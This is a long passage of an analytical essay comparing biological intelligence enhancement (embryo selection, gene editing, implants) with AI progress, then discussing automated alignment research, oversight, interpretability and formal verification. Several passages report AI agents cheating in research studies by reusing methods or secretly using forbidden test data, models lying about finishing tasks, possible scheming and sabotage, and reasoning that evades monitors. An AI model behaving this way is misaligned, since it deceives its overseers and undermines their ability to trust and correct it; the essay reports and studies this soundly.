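Even when everything goes well, parents can't count on the average gain. Karavani and colleagues studied families with up to 20 grown children, and the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them. They calculate that even if a prediction captured every genetic influence on IQ, a child's IQ could easily differ from it by 13 points. Parents might also select for traits they don't want. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges a weak genetic link between higher IQ and autism, though most other psychiatric conditions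 are linked to lower IQ. He suggests leaving the variants behind the autism link out of the calculation.

Nobody has yet measured the adult intelligence of people whose parents selected them as embryos through polygenic screening. Branwen dates the first baby from screening on several traits to mid-2020, so that child is now six. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 medical review, calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from models. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, which studied breast cancer scores, advises against using such screening on its own in routine care, partly because researchers have not fully tested the scores in embryos.

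### The seven-standard-deviation target

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen sets a much larger target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of 205, because he thinks solving alignment may be beyond everyone alive today. He estimates that one person in a trillion would naturally reach that level, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived.

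Choosing among ten embryos with a score that explains 33 percent of the variance covers less than a tenth of that distance. Making more embryos would not close the gap, because average parents would need more embryos than there are atoms in the Earth, assuming the bell curve held that far out.

The target is less absurd genetically than that suggests. Suppose that 1,000 variants affected intelligence equally and that each was as common as its alternative. People would carry an average of 1,000 of the 2,000 possible favourable copies, with a standard deviation of about 22. Someone with all 2,000 would be about 45 standard deviations above that average. No couple will ever produce that combination by chance, but a method that deliberately accumulated favourable variants could go well beyond the natural range.

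Benson-Tilsen bases his estimate on a genetic score that explains 12 percent of the variance in IQ, which means it correlates with IQ at about one third. He reckons that raising a genome's score by 10 standard deviations would therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That is less than half of his target of seven standard deviations, which would take a rise of about 20 standard deviations in the score for a child of average parents.

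All these figures also depend on the assumption that the effects of genetic variants, measured in ordinary people, keep adding up in genomes unlike any that have existed. Breeders have pushed farm animals' traits far outside their original range, so the assumption could hold for some way beyond the current human range. It could also fail, since variants that are harmless separately might be harmful together. Benson-Tilsen describes the numbers in his overview's table of methods as made up.

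### Iterated selection and laboratory-made eggs

The most discussed way to accumulate genetic variants is iterated embryo selection. *Iterated embryo selection*, an online reference article, traces the idea to a 2009 proposal by Carl Shulman. Scientists would select the best embryos from a group and take stem cells from them instead of implanting them. They would turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each round would take six months or less, so ten generations could fit into about five years. They put the gain from ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos at under 130 IQ points.

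The children would be less closely related to the people raising them, because the process mixes DNA from many donors. Using only a few donors would cause the harms of inbreeding. MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Shulman had worked, said this might be the only biological method powerful enough to change the odds of building a safe AI first, but the institute could not say whether it would raise or lower them.

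Iterated selection in humans depends on turning stem cells into working eggs and sperm, which scientists can do with mouse cells but not yet with human cells. According to the National Academies' *In Vitro–Derived Human Gametes as a Reproductive Technology* (2023), Katsuhiko Hayashi's group had reproduced the whole development of mouse eggs in the laboratory, and Mitinori Saitou's had done the same for mouse sperm. In June 2026 the American company Conception announced the first early human egg cells made from stem cells, in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026). It had turned blood cells into stem cells and grown those into miniature ovaries, but the eggs inside are too immature to be fertilised. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that human cells reached an early stage of sperm development inside live mice but went no further.

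Another team took a shortcut by putting the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg and inducing the egg to discard half of the chromosomes, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists made functional human eggs with skin cells* explains. The team made 82 eggs this way, and 9 percent of the resulting embryos developed for six days. Hayashi judged the technique too inefficient and risky for clinics, according to Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells*. The technique also uses up one donated egg for each egg it makes, so it would not give parents hundreds of embryos to choose from.

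Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle to iterated selection is epigenetic. Sperm and eggs carry chemical marks that control which genes are active in the embryo, and a cell with an excellent genome but the wrong marks will not grow into a healthy baby. Researchers don't fully know what the right marks are or how to restore them, and they can't show that a method is safe without following children for years, so any timetable is a guess.

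### Gene editing

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. Branwen assumed that doctors could safely make about five edits to an embryo and that each would add 0.2 IQ points if it hit a variant that affects intelligence, for a total of one point. If only one in ten of the variants in a genetic score affects intelligence and the rest merely sit near one that does, the expected gain falls to a tenth of a point. Selection does not have this problem, because a variant that is only a marker still helps predict which embryo has the better genes.

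The number of edits could grow. Branwen cites a 2019 experiment that raised the record for edits in a single cell from about 60 to about 2,600, but it changed repeated copies of the same stretch of DNA, which is much easier than changing thousands of different ones. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, interviewed in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, expects editing many sites at once to be "quite a few years away". His company sells embryo selection, so he has an interest in that view, but the technical reasons for it are sound. Doctors already use gene editing to treat some blood diseases, but no trial is using it to raise intelligence.

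Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But the editing molecules would have to reach billions of brain cells without damaging them, and many genes that affect intelligence act mostly in childhood. Benson-Tilsen gives two or three standard deviations as an optimistic upper limit on the gain in intelligence.

### Brain implants

Present-day implants restore lost abilities. Companies such as Neuralink are running trials in which paralysed people control a computer through electrodes that record from the brain. Hampson and colleagues (2018) tested whether stimulation could improve memory in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region vital to memory, for medical reasons. They recorded activity there and played back patterns modelled on each patient's own successful memories, which improved scores on memory tests by about 35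 percent. The group was small, many of the patients already had poor memories, and nobody has shown the same gain in healthy people.

According to Benson-Tilsen's overview, current brain implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and a large gain in problem-solving would require more than a million. He says today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, so using a hundred times as many could do serious harm. Connecting a brain to a computer would also require software that does something useful with the signals of a thinking brain, and nobody knows how to write it. He is more hopeful about linking distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, because neurons can learn to use new connections to other neurons, but neither idea is close to a trial.

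### How engineers improve machines

Engineers can give an AI system more computation, better algorithms, more practice, more time to think or more copies of itself to work with. A language model begins by learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports that prediction error falls by about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in training computation, provided that the model and the data grow too. Returns diminish, as they do with embryo selection, but a company can buy more chips, whereas embryo selection is limited by the number of eggs a woman has.

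Better algorithms get the same result with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. AI systems now do part of the research behind these improvements.

Models practice through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised one model's success rate on a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils from 16 to 71 percent. When the model answered each question 64 times and the researchers took the most common answer, the rate rose to 87 percent without further training. Reinforcement learning works best where a grader can check answers reliably, as in mathematics and programming, so it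 helps less with tasks such as judging whether a policy is wise.

Companies also run several copies of a model as a team, with one dividing up the work and the others doing the parts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that such a team beat a single agent by 90 percent on its internal test of research tasks, though its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that a team with a central coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. But on a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team they tested did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

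The price of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, though the rate varies between tests. In January 2025, answering a PhD-level science test with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that is far steeper than the average. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

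These figures are prices for a fixed level of ability. People who want the best available model, or who have it reason for longer, may pay as much as before or more. But an ability that only a well-funded laboratory can afford this year may cost very little in two years, and no biological enhancement has ever spread that fast.

### People working with AI

For most people today, the largest cognitive enhancement available is an AI assistant. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave consultants at a large firm realistic tasks to do with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants using it worked about 25 percent faster and produced markedly better work. On a task the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those working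 without it.

A person with an AI usually does better than a person without one, but often worse than the AI by itself. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, the pair scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below whichever partner did better alone. Pairs tended to do better than the stronger partner when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images.

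Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 scored much higher than the doctors when used alone. They asked 50 doctors to diagnose patients from written case histories. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 92 percent, but the researchers had prompted it more carefully than the doctors did, and a written case leaves out the work of questioning and examining a patient.

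These experiments used models that are now well out of date, so they provide little evidence of how good AI is at diagnosis today. But people's difficulty in judging when to trust a machine may matter more now. If human-AI pairs do worse than the AI alone mainly when the AI is the stronger partner, then as models improve, people will make results worse in more tasks unless they learn when to leave the AI's answer alone. This creates a dilemma in work that could cause or prevent a catastrophe, because a person who always defers to the AI no longer provides a check on it.

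Relying on AI can also weaken the skills people need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28 percent before the centres introduced it to 22 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and had no control group, so a change in workload or patients might explain part of the fall.

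Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than those who practised without one, but scored 17 percent lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and largely removed the harm to exam scores. How people use an assistant therefore seems to matter as much as whether they have one.

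### The methods compared

The gains below are not directly comparable, because IQ points don't apply to machines and some figures are measured while others are guesses. The delay is the time before the method could affect difficult research or decisions.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Size of gain | Delay | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing lead exposure | In use | About 4 points for a moderately exposed child | About 20 years | No, the benefit lasts |
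| Preventing iodine deficiency | In use | Up to about 12 points where deficiency is severe | About 20 years | No, the benefit lasts |
| Schooling | In use | 1 to 5 points per year | Years | Largely lasting |
| Stimulant drugs | On sale for medical conditions | About 1.5 points, and possibly a loss on hard problems | Hours | Yes, within days |
| Embryo selection | On sale | Roughly 2 to 6 points from five embryos, before losses in IVF | 20 to 25 years | No |
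| Iterated embryo selection | Proposed | Perhaps 50 points or more, untested | Unknown, plus 20 to 25 years | No, and children inherit it |
| Embryo editing for intelligence | Proposed | About 1 point or less with five edits | Unknown, plus 20 to 25 years | No, and children inherit it |
| Adult brain editing for intelligence | Proposed | 30 to 45 points as an optimistic limit | Unknown | Probably not |
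| Brain implants | In trials for patients | No proven gain in healthy people | Unknown | Partly, by further surgery |
| Better AI models | On sale | Large but uneven across tasks | Months | Yes if the company runs the model, no once it publishes the weights |
| People assisted by AI | In wide use | From large gains to losses, depending on the task | Immediate | Yes, though skills may have declined |

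## Solving technical safety problems

AI alignment is the safety problem that people most often hope greater intelligence will solve. Some want to make human researchers more intelligent, and others want AI systems to do the research. Both groups doubt that today's researchers will solve alignment in time without help.

### Enhanced people as alignment researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares think that today's alignment researchers have no solution and could not tell a real one from one that only seems to work. On If Anyone Builds It, they compare these researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly convinced themselves they could turn lead into gold. Physicists can now do this by knocking particles out of lead atoms, but an alchemist's certainty was no evidence that he could. Scientists usually recover from such mistakes because their experiments keep failing until they change their minds or retire.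 But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone.

They therefore want researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few clues, decades before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. People somewhat more able than Einstein might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they won't. This prediction concerns calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Calibration and problem-solving are different abilities, and nobody has tested whether raising one far beyond the normal range would raise the other.

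The other half of the argument is that enhanced people would keep human motives, which Yudkowsky and Soares call being "pre-aligned". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that what he calls enhanced human labour inherits human motives by default, whereas engineers have to work out how to give an AI the motives they want. He includes in this category whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to preserve that person's abilities and motives. An emulation could run fast and copy itself, unlike a biological brain, but nobody knows how to build one.

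*If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a team of geniuses might try to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is manageable if the people are already visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly and they work in a well-designed institution. Genetic enhancement makes the first condition hard to meet, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. An institution would have to wait until the enhanced embryos became adults and then choose among them, at least two decades after their parents chose enhancement. That delay is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop first.

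Enhanced people might also help without solving alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal for collaborators on the same website, suggests they could design better treaties and professional rules. They could also speed up medicine and science, which would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI for the same benefits.

### Handing the research to AI

AI systems can already work on alignment. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues for using them because AI will speed up its own development. If safety still depends on slow and scarce human experts, they will run out of time. The paper proposes aiming for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could do that could also build the lesser system. Many copies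 of the lesser system could then work on aligning superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best humans can't solve would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that people couldn't check its proposals. Carlsmith agrees that checking is the central difficulty. He thinks the plan has a real chance, but only if people can evaluate the research, deal with AI systems that scheme against them, and put enough time and money into the work.

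Some kinds of safety research are harder to evaluate than others. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion. Other work resembles ordinary science, where researchers propose an explanation and test it with further experiments. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating both. He worries most about conceptual research, such as deciding whether a theory of how AI systems form goals will still hold for a system far more capable than today's. People can judge such work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have a poor record of settling questions that way in philosophy and politics.

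People can also judge work partly by where it came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent such a story. A superintelligent suspect could invent it easily. Similarly, a supervisor may catch an honest programmer's mistakes but miss a flaw that a dishonest programmer has hidden. Checking AI research is therefore much harder if the AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith hopes that scheming will not arise, or that researchers will detect and prevent it. He also considers getting good research out of scheming AI systems, but finds that option frightening.

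An AI system doing alignment research would also need ordinary resources. Alignment is a young field with few experts to give feedback and few finished examples to learn from. A company might also build an excellent AI researcher but give it too little computing power, or release the next model before the researcher had finished its work.

### Errors that nobody notices

Even an honest AI could mislead its supervisors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment involves many tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't test whether a powerful AI is safe by letting it run a power grid, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what it means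 for the real system.

Human researchers make mistakes in such judgements too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards an AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some will also be unlike human errors. An AI might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would alert the model being tested. Obvious errors are already common. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such tasks 29 percent of the time.

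Correct pieces of research can still add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 50 percent chance of scheming, and that ten papers each halve the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5 percent. This problem is likely to be worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share the same training and may share the same blind spots.

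In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment the correction might come only after someone has released a dangerous system. Their argument means that reviewers' approval is weak evidence that AI-led research is right. It doesn't show that the research will fail, and they list experiments that could make it safer.

### What AI researchers have achieved

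Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early trial in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did research largely by themselves. Their task was to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising superhuman AI. The measure was

gap recovered = (trained model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

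Two human researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The AI agents then worked for five days, for a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97 percent at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94 percent on mathematics problems they hadn't worked with and 47 percent on programming problems. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

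In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later set five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and leaks of private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way of training a small model, trained the model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five public tests. It repeated this process for up to two days. The researchers rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. They also kept one safety test hidden from the agents.

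The agents' best methods closed the gap to a perfect score by between 26 percent, for flattery, and 96 percent, for exploiting loopholes in a task. For all ten problems, the model also improved on the hidden test, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20 percent. This exaggerates the difference, because the agents could learn from more than 150 attempts and the researchers had no chance to revise. When Anthropic compared the best AI method for deception with the best human one, the AI's advantage was only 20 percent. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so being able to make repeated attempts cheaply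 is a real advantage for the agents.

Chen and colleagues also let a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released closed 72 percent. This is better evidence than the April trial that such research can help with commercial models. But Anthropic's own training has to prevent many kinds of misbehaviour beyond these ten, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

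In both studies, some agents cheated. In the April study, one agent skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to give whichever answer came up most often. In the later study, a monitoring model found cheating in 2.4 percent of about 1,600 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others had secretly used forbidden test data. Since the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, the true rate could be higher.

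These studies are strong evidence that AI can speed up work on known problems with good tests. Chen and colleagues chose such problems partly because they could check whether a method works with a test instead of relying on a fallible reviewer. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the conceptual research that worries Carlsmith, or about the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues expect to go wrong.

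### Helping people check AI

Researchers are also trying to use AI to help people supervise AI better, an approach known as scalable or amplified oversight. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the human limits this approach must overcome. People make biased judgements, disagree about values, have limited attention, struggle to imagine what would have happened otherwise, and often lack the expertise to check an answer.

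In 2025 Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI assistance with checking the factual claims in an AI's answers, which people already find hard. They used an AI's verdict when the AI was confident and a person's verdict when it wasn't, which was more accurate than using either alone. Giving the people an AI assistant improved their accuracy further. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at judging when to trust it. These results suggest a partial remedy for the weak performance of many human-AI pairs, at least for claims that someone can look up.

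Another method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than they do decides which is right. Khan and colleagues (2024) tried this with questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. But the debaters could quote the story, and the quotations were easy to verify. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained people could judge new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, however well AI systems debated it. He suggests testing such methods on recent discoveries that the AI has not seen, to find out whether people outside the field can use the AI to reach the known answer.

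Supervisors could rely less on an AI's arguments if they could see what it was thinking. This is one aim of interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model. Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to explain models completely by breaking them down into understandable parts. In December, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better than seeking a complete explanation, which has proved difficult, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools on its working systems. Its team also uses interpretability to investigate why models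 have misbehaved. But Lindsey doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

The need for better tools is becoming more urgent because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This also affects automated research. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that its monitor had caught most of Opus 4.8's cheating, because that model still tended to reveal bad intentions in its reasoning, but a newer model might not do so.

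### Proofs about software

Formal verification avoids much of the checking problem. A programmer writes a precise statement of what a piece of software will or won't do, then proves it mathematically. A small, well-tested program called a proof checker checks every step, so nobody has to understand the proof or trust its author, who could be an AI. The obstacle has been the labour involved, as verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts about 20 person-years.

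Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the clearest case so far of AI speeding up a protective technology. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that programmers build into their own software. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs, a method that can miss the one input that causes a failure. Claude proved, for example, that some test programs could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Attackers often use such errors to break in. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete the proof. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal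 Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), by the software researcher Alperen Keles, puts it at a billion.

The comparison with seL4 flatters the new work somewhat. The seL4 team proved that the whole kernel behaves as its design says, which is far more than proving that a program will not crash in certain ways. The proofs for the libraries also leave out a good deal:

- inputs larger than the set size
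- programs that run several tasks at once, and any part of a library that the test program never uses
- code compiled for x86 chips, which are far more common than the RISC-V chips that the proofs assume
- faults that have nothing to do with the properties proved

Some of these gaps are already narrowing. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip believes it is the first such proof.

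The last gap is harder to close, because someone has to decide what to prove. Banking software that never crashes may still pay the wrong person. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck is shifting to describing the program and its purpose correctly. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their point is sound, since a checker can't detect that a programmer proved the wrong thing. They are also enthusiastic about using AI to find bugs, and cite a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated a software package into formal logic and produced 16 sets of corrections after a couple of short prompts.

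The main obstacle to using proofs for alignment is specifying the goal. Programmers can define a memory error exactly, but nobody can yet define mathematically what it means for an AI to do what people intend. Secure software can still limit the harm from a misaligned AI by making it harder for the AI to break out of its computer or take over other computers. Carlsmith counts such hardening as one way to make progress on safety, and he describes the ability to verify the safety of AI systems themselves as a possible later milestone.

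### Does alignment gain less than capabilities research?

Benson-Tilsen's strongest argument against his own position, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, is that extra brainpower may help capabilities research more than alignment. He argues that capabilities researchers can run many informative experiments because they can always see what the latest systems fail to do. Their ideas also combine easily, so a new training method may work with dozens of existing designs. He thinks that in alignment, the most important problems will appear only in real AGI, and that a new idea often just rules out some possible solutions.

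Alignment may also be harder to divide among many people. Benson-Tilsen compares it with P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that certain families of arguments can't settle it, and anyone who hasn't learned those results will probably waste years on an approach that can't work. Finally, he thinks alignment depends more on patience, humility, good judgement and a habit of looking for ways a plan could fail. An enhancement that raised only IQ would leave these unchanged.

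The claim about experiments now looks too strong. Chen and colleagues could measure ten kinds of misbehaviour and test hundreds of remedies. Carlsmith points out that alignment researchers can examine and alter every part of a model, run experiments at computer speed, and often use less computing power than capabilities researchers do. Several researchers interviewed in early 2026 for Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* said that alignment had turned out easier than they feared, partly because companies release models in small steps and can learn from their mistakes. One of them, David Dalrymple of the British research agency ARIA, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

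But all this experience comes from systems that people can still mostly understand. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet superhuman. Benson-Tilsen's objection is about what happens once they are, so nobody can test it directly yet, and success with today's models is only indirect evidence against it.

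The evidence about dividing up the work is also mixed. Anthropic's nine agents worked well in parallel, but only when the researchers gave each a different starting point. Otherwise, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the human researchers. Their task was to improve a single score. Adding more agents, even hundreds, might help little with work that requires one mind to grasp many constraints at once.

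A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows why the parts of a job that nobody can speed up matter so much. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest goes no faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI makes 95 percent of capabilities research ten times faster, but only 80 percent of alignment research. Capabilities research as a whole then goes 6.9 times faster and alignment research 3.6 times. In the earlier worked example, superintelligence would arrive after about 7 years instead of 50, and the total risk would rise from 14.4 percent to about 20 percent. If alignment research also went 6.9 times faster, the risk would fall to about 11 percent. The percentages are invented, but a modest difference in how much of each field AI can speed up is enough to turn a fall in risk into a rise.

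Carlsmith argues that companies also need to evaluate AI's work in medicine, engineering and capabilities research, so they have a strong commercial reason to solve the same problem. But an undetected flaw in the case for a powerful system's safety would do far more harm than one in capabilities research, where the company can start again.

### A few brilliant people or many able ones

Benson-Tilsen partly answers his own objection by suggesting that alignment gains most from extremely able people, while capabilities research also gains from a larger number of fairly able ones. If so, an enhancement that produced a few thousand geniuses would shift the balance towards safety more than one that made millions of people slightly more intelligent.

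A single enhancement would probably produce both more geniuses and more very able people. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points, the number of people per million scoring at least 160 would increase almost fourfold, from 32 to about 123. The number scoring at least 130 would only double, but this would add about 25,000 people per million. The effect on safety would depend on how much more each of the 91 extra geniuses contributed to alignment than the others did, and on how many of the 25,000 took jobs making AI more powerful.

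There is evidence that differences in ability matter in science even among very able people. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed people who had scored in the top 1 percent on a mathematics test at about age 13. The highest scorers among them later published more scientific papers and earned more patents, even when compared with others who had the same level of degree. This supports the idea that a good education can't simply replace exceptional ability. But papers and patents come from every kind of science, and the study provides no evidence on whether alignment research depends on such people more than capabilities research does.

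Experiments with AI researchers, however, suggest that exceptional ability matters less, at least for problems with a clear score. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, an expert's sense of which ideas are worth trying. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea than when they chose their own. If most alignment problems turn out to be of this kind, many copies of a capable AI will be more useful than a few geniuses, and they are available now. The case for exceptional people is stronger if alignment needs a new theory that no experiment can confirm in time, but no study has compared people of different ability on that kind of work.

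Exceptional people also help only if they choose to work on the problem. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that several million people already have an IQ above 145, and observed that almost none of them work on AI risk. Benson-Tilsen warns that gifted children might grow up hearing that AI is dangerous and still take well-paid jobs making it more powerful.

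## Foreseeing and analysing risks

To reduce a danger, people must first notice it, estimate its likelihood, trace how it interacts with other dangers and judge whether a proposed remedy would work. Enhancement helps more with the steps limited by a shortage of good thinking than with those limited by a shortage of data.

The history of the ozone layer involves both shortages. In 1974, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reasoned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. But nobody predicted the ozone hole over Antarctica, which British scientists found through measurements and reported in 1985, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds. Many of the gases that replaced CFCs trap heat, so governments later had to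 agree to phase those down too.

Tracing interactions probably demands the most thought. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue that when a complex system such as civilisation collapses, its vulnerabilities may matter more than the event that triggers the collapse. A volcanic eruption that dims the sun for two summers will kill far more people if grain stores are low and governments ban food exports. An analyst has to understand volcanoes, farming and trade politics together to foresee this.

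### Risks that people might be unable to understand

In 2010 Philippe Verdoux, a pen name of the philosopher Émile P. Torres, argued that the human mind limits risk analysis in two ways. First, some dangers may be too complex for any one person to grasp, even if humanity as a whole knows enough to understand them. *Notes to Why "Why Transhumanism Won't Work" Won't Work* (2010), from Verdoux's blog, suggests that enhancement could narrow this gap between individual and collective knowledge. Second, Verdoux argued that human brains may be unable to form the concepts needed to understand some risks, just as the philosopher Colin McGinn thinks they may be unable to form the concepts that would explain consciousness.

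Torres (2016), in *A New Doomsday Argument*, compares people to chipmunks. A chipmunk can't understand what an electron is, so it can't know that a burst of radiation from space might kill it, or even that it is missing something. Torres sees no reason to think people are different. Humanity's long survival doesn't show that we are safe, because nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone.

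This argument is hard to test, because nobody can describe an unknowable risk without showing that it is knowable. But the very low estimate of natural extinction risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite limits how common such risks could be in nature. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derived the estimate from the survival of the genus *Homo*, so it covers every natural hazard, including those nobody has thought of. The estimate also fits the extinction rates of other mammals, so the researchers doubt that survivorship bias explains it. Unknowable risks are therefore more worrying if they come from new technology. People can usually understand the technology they design, at least in part, but this may become less true as AI designs more of it.

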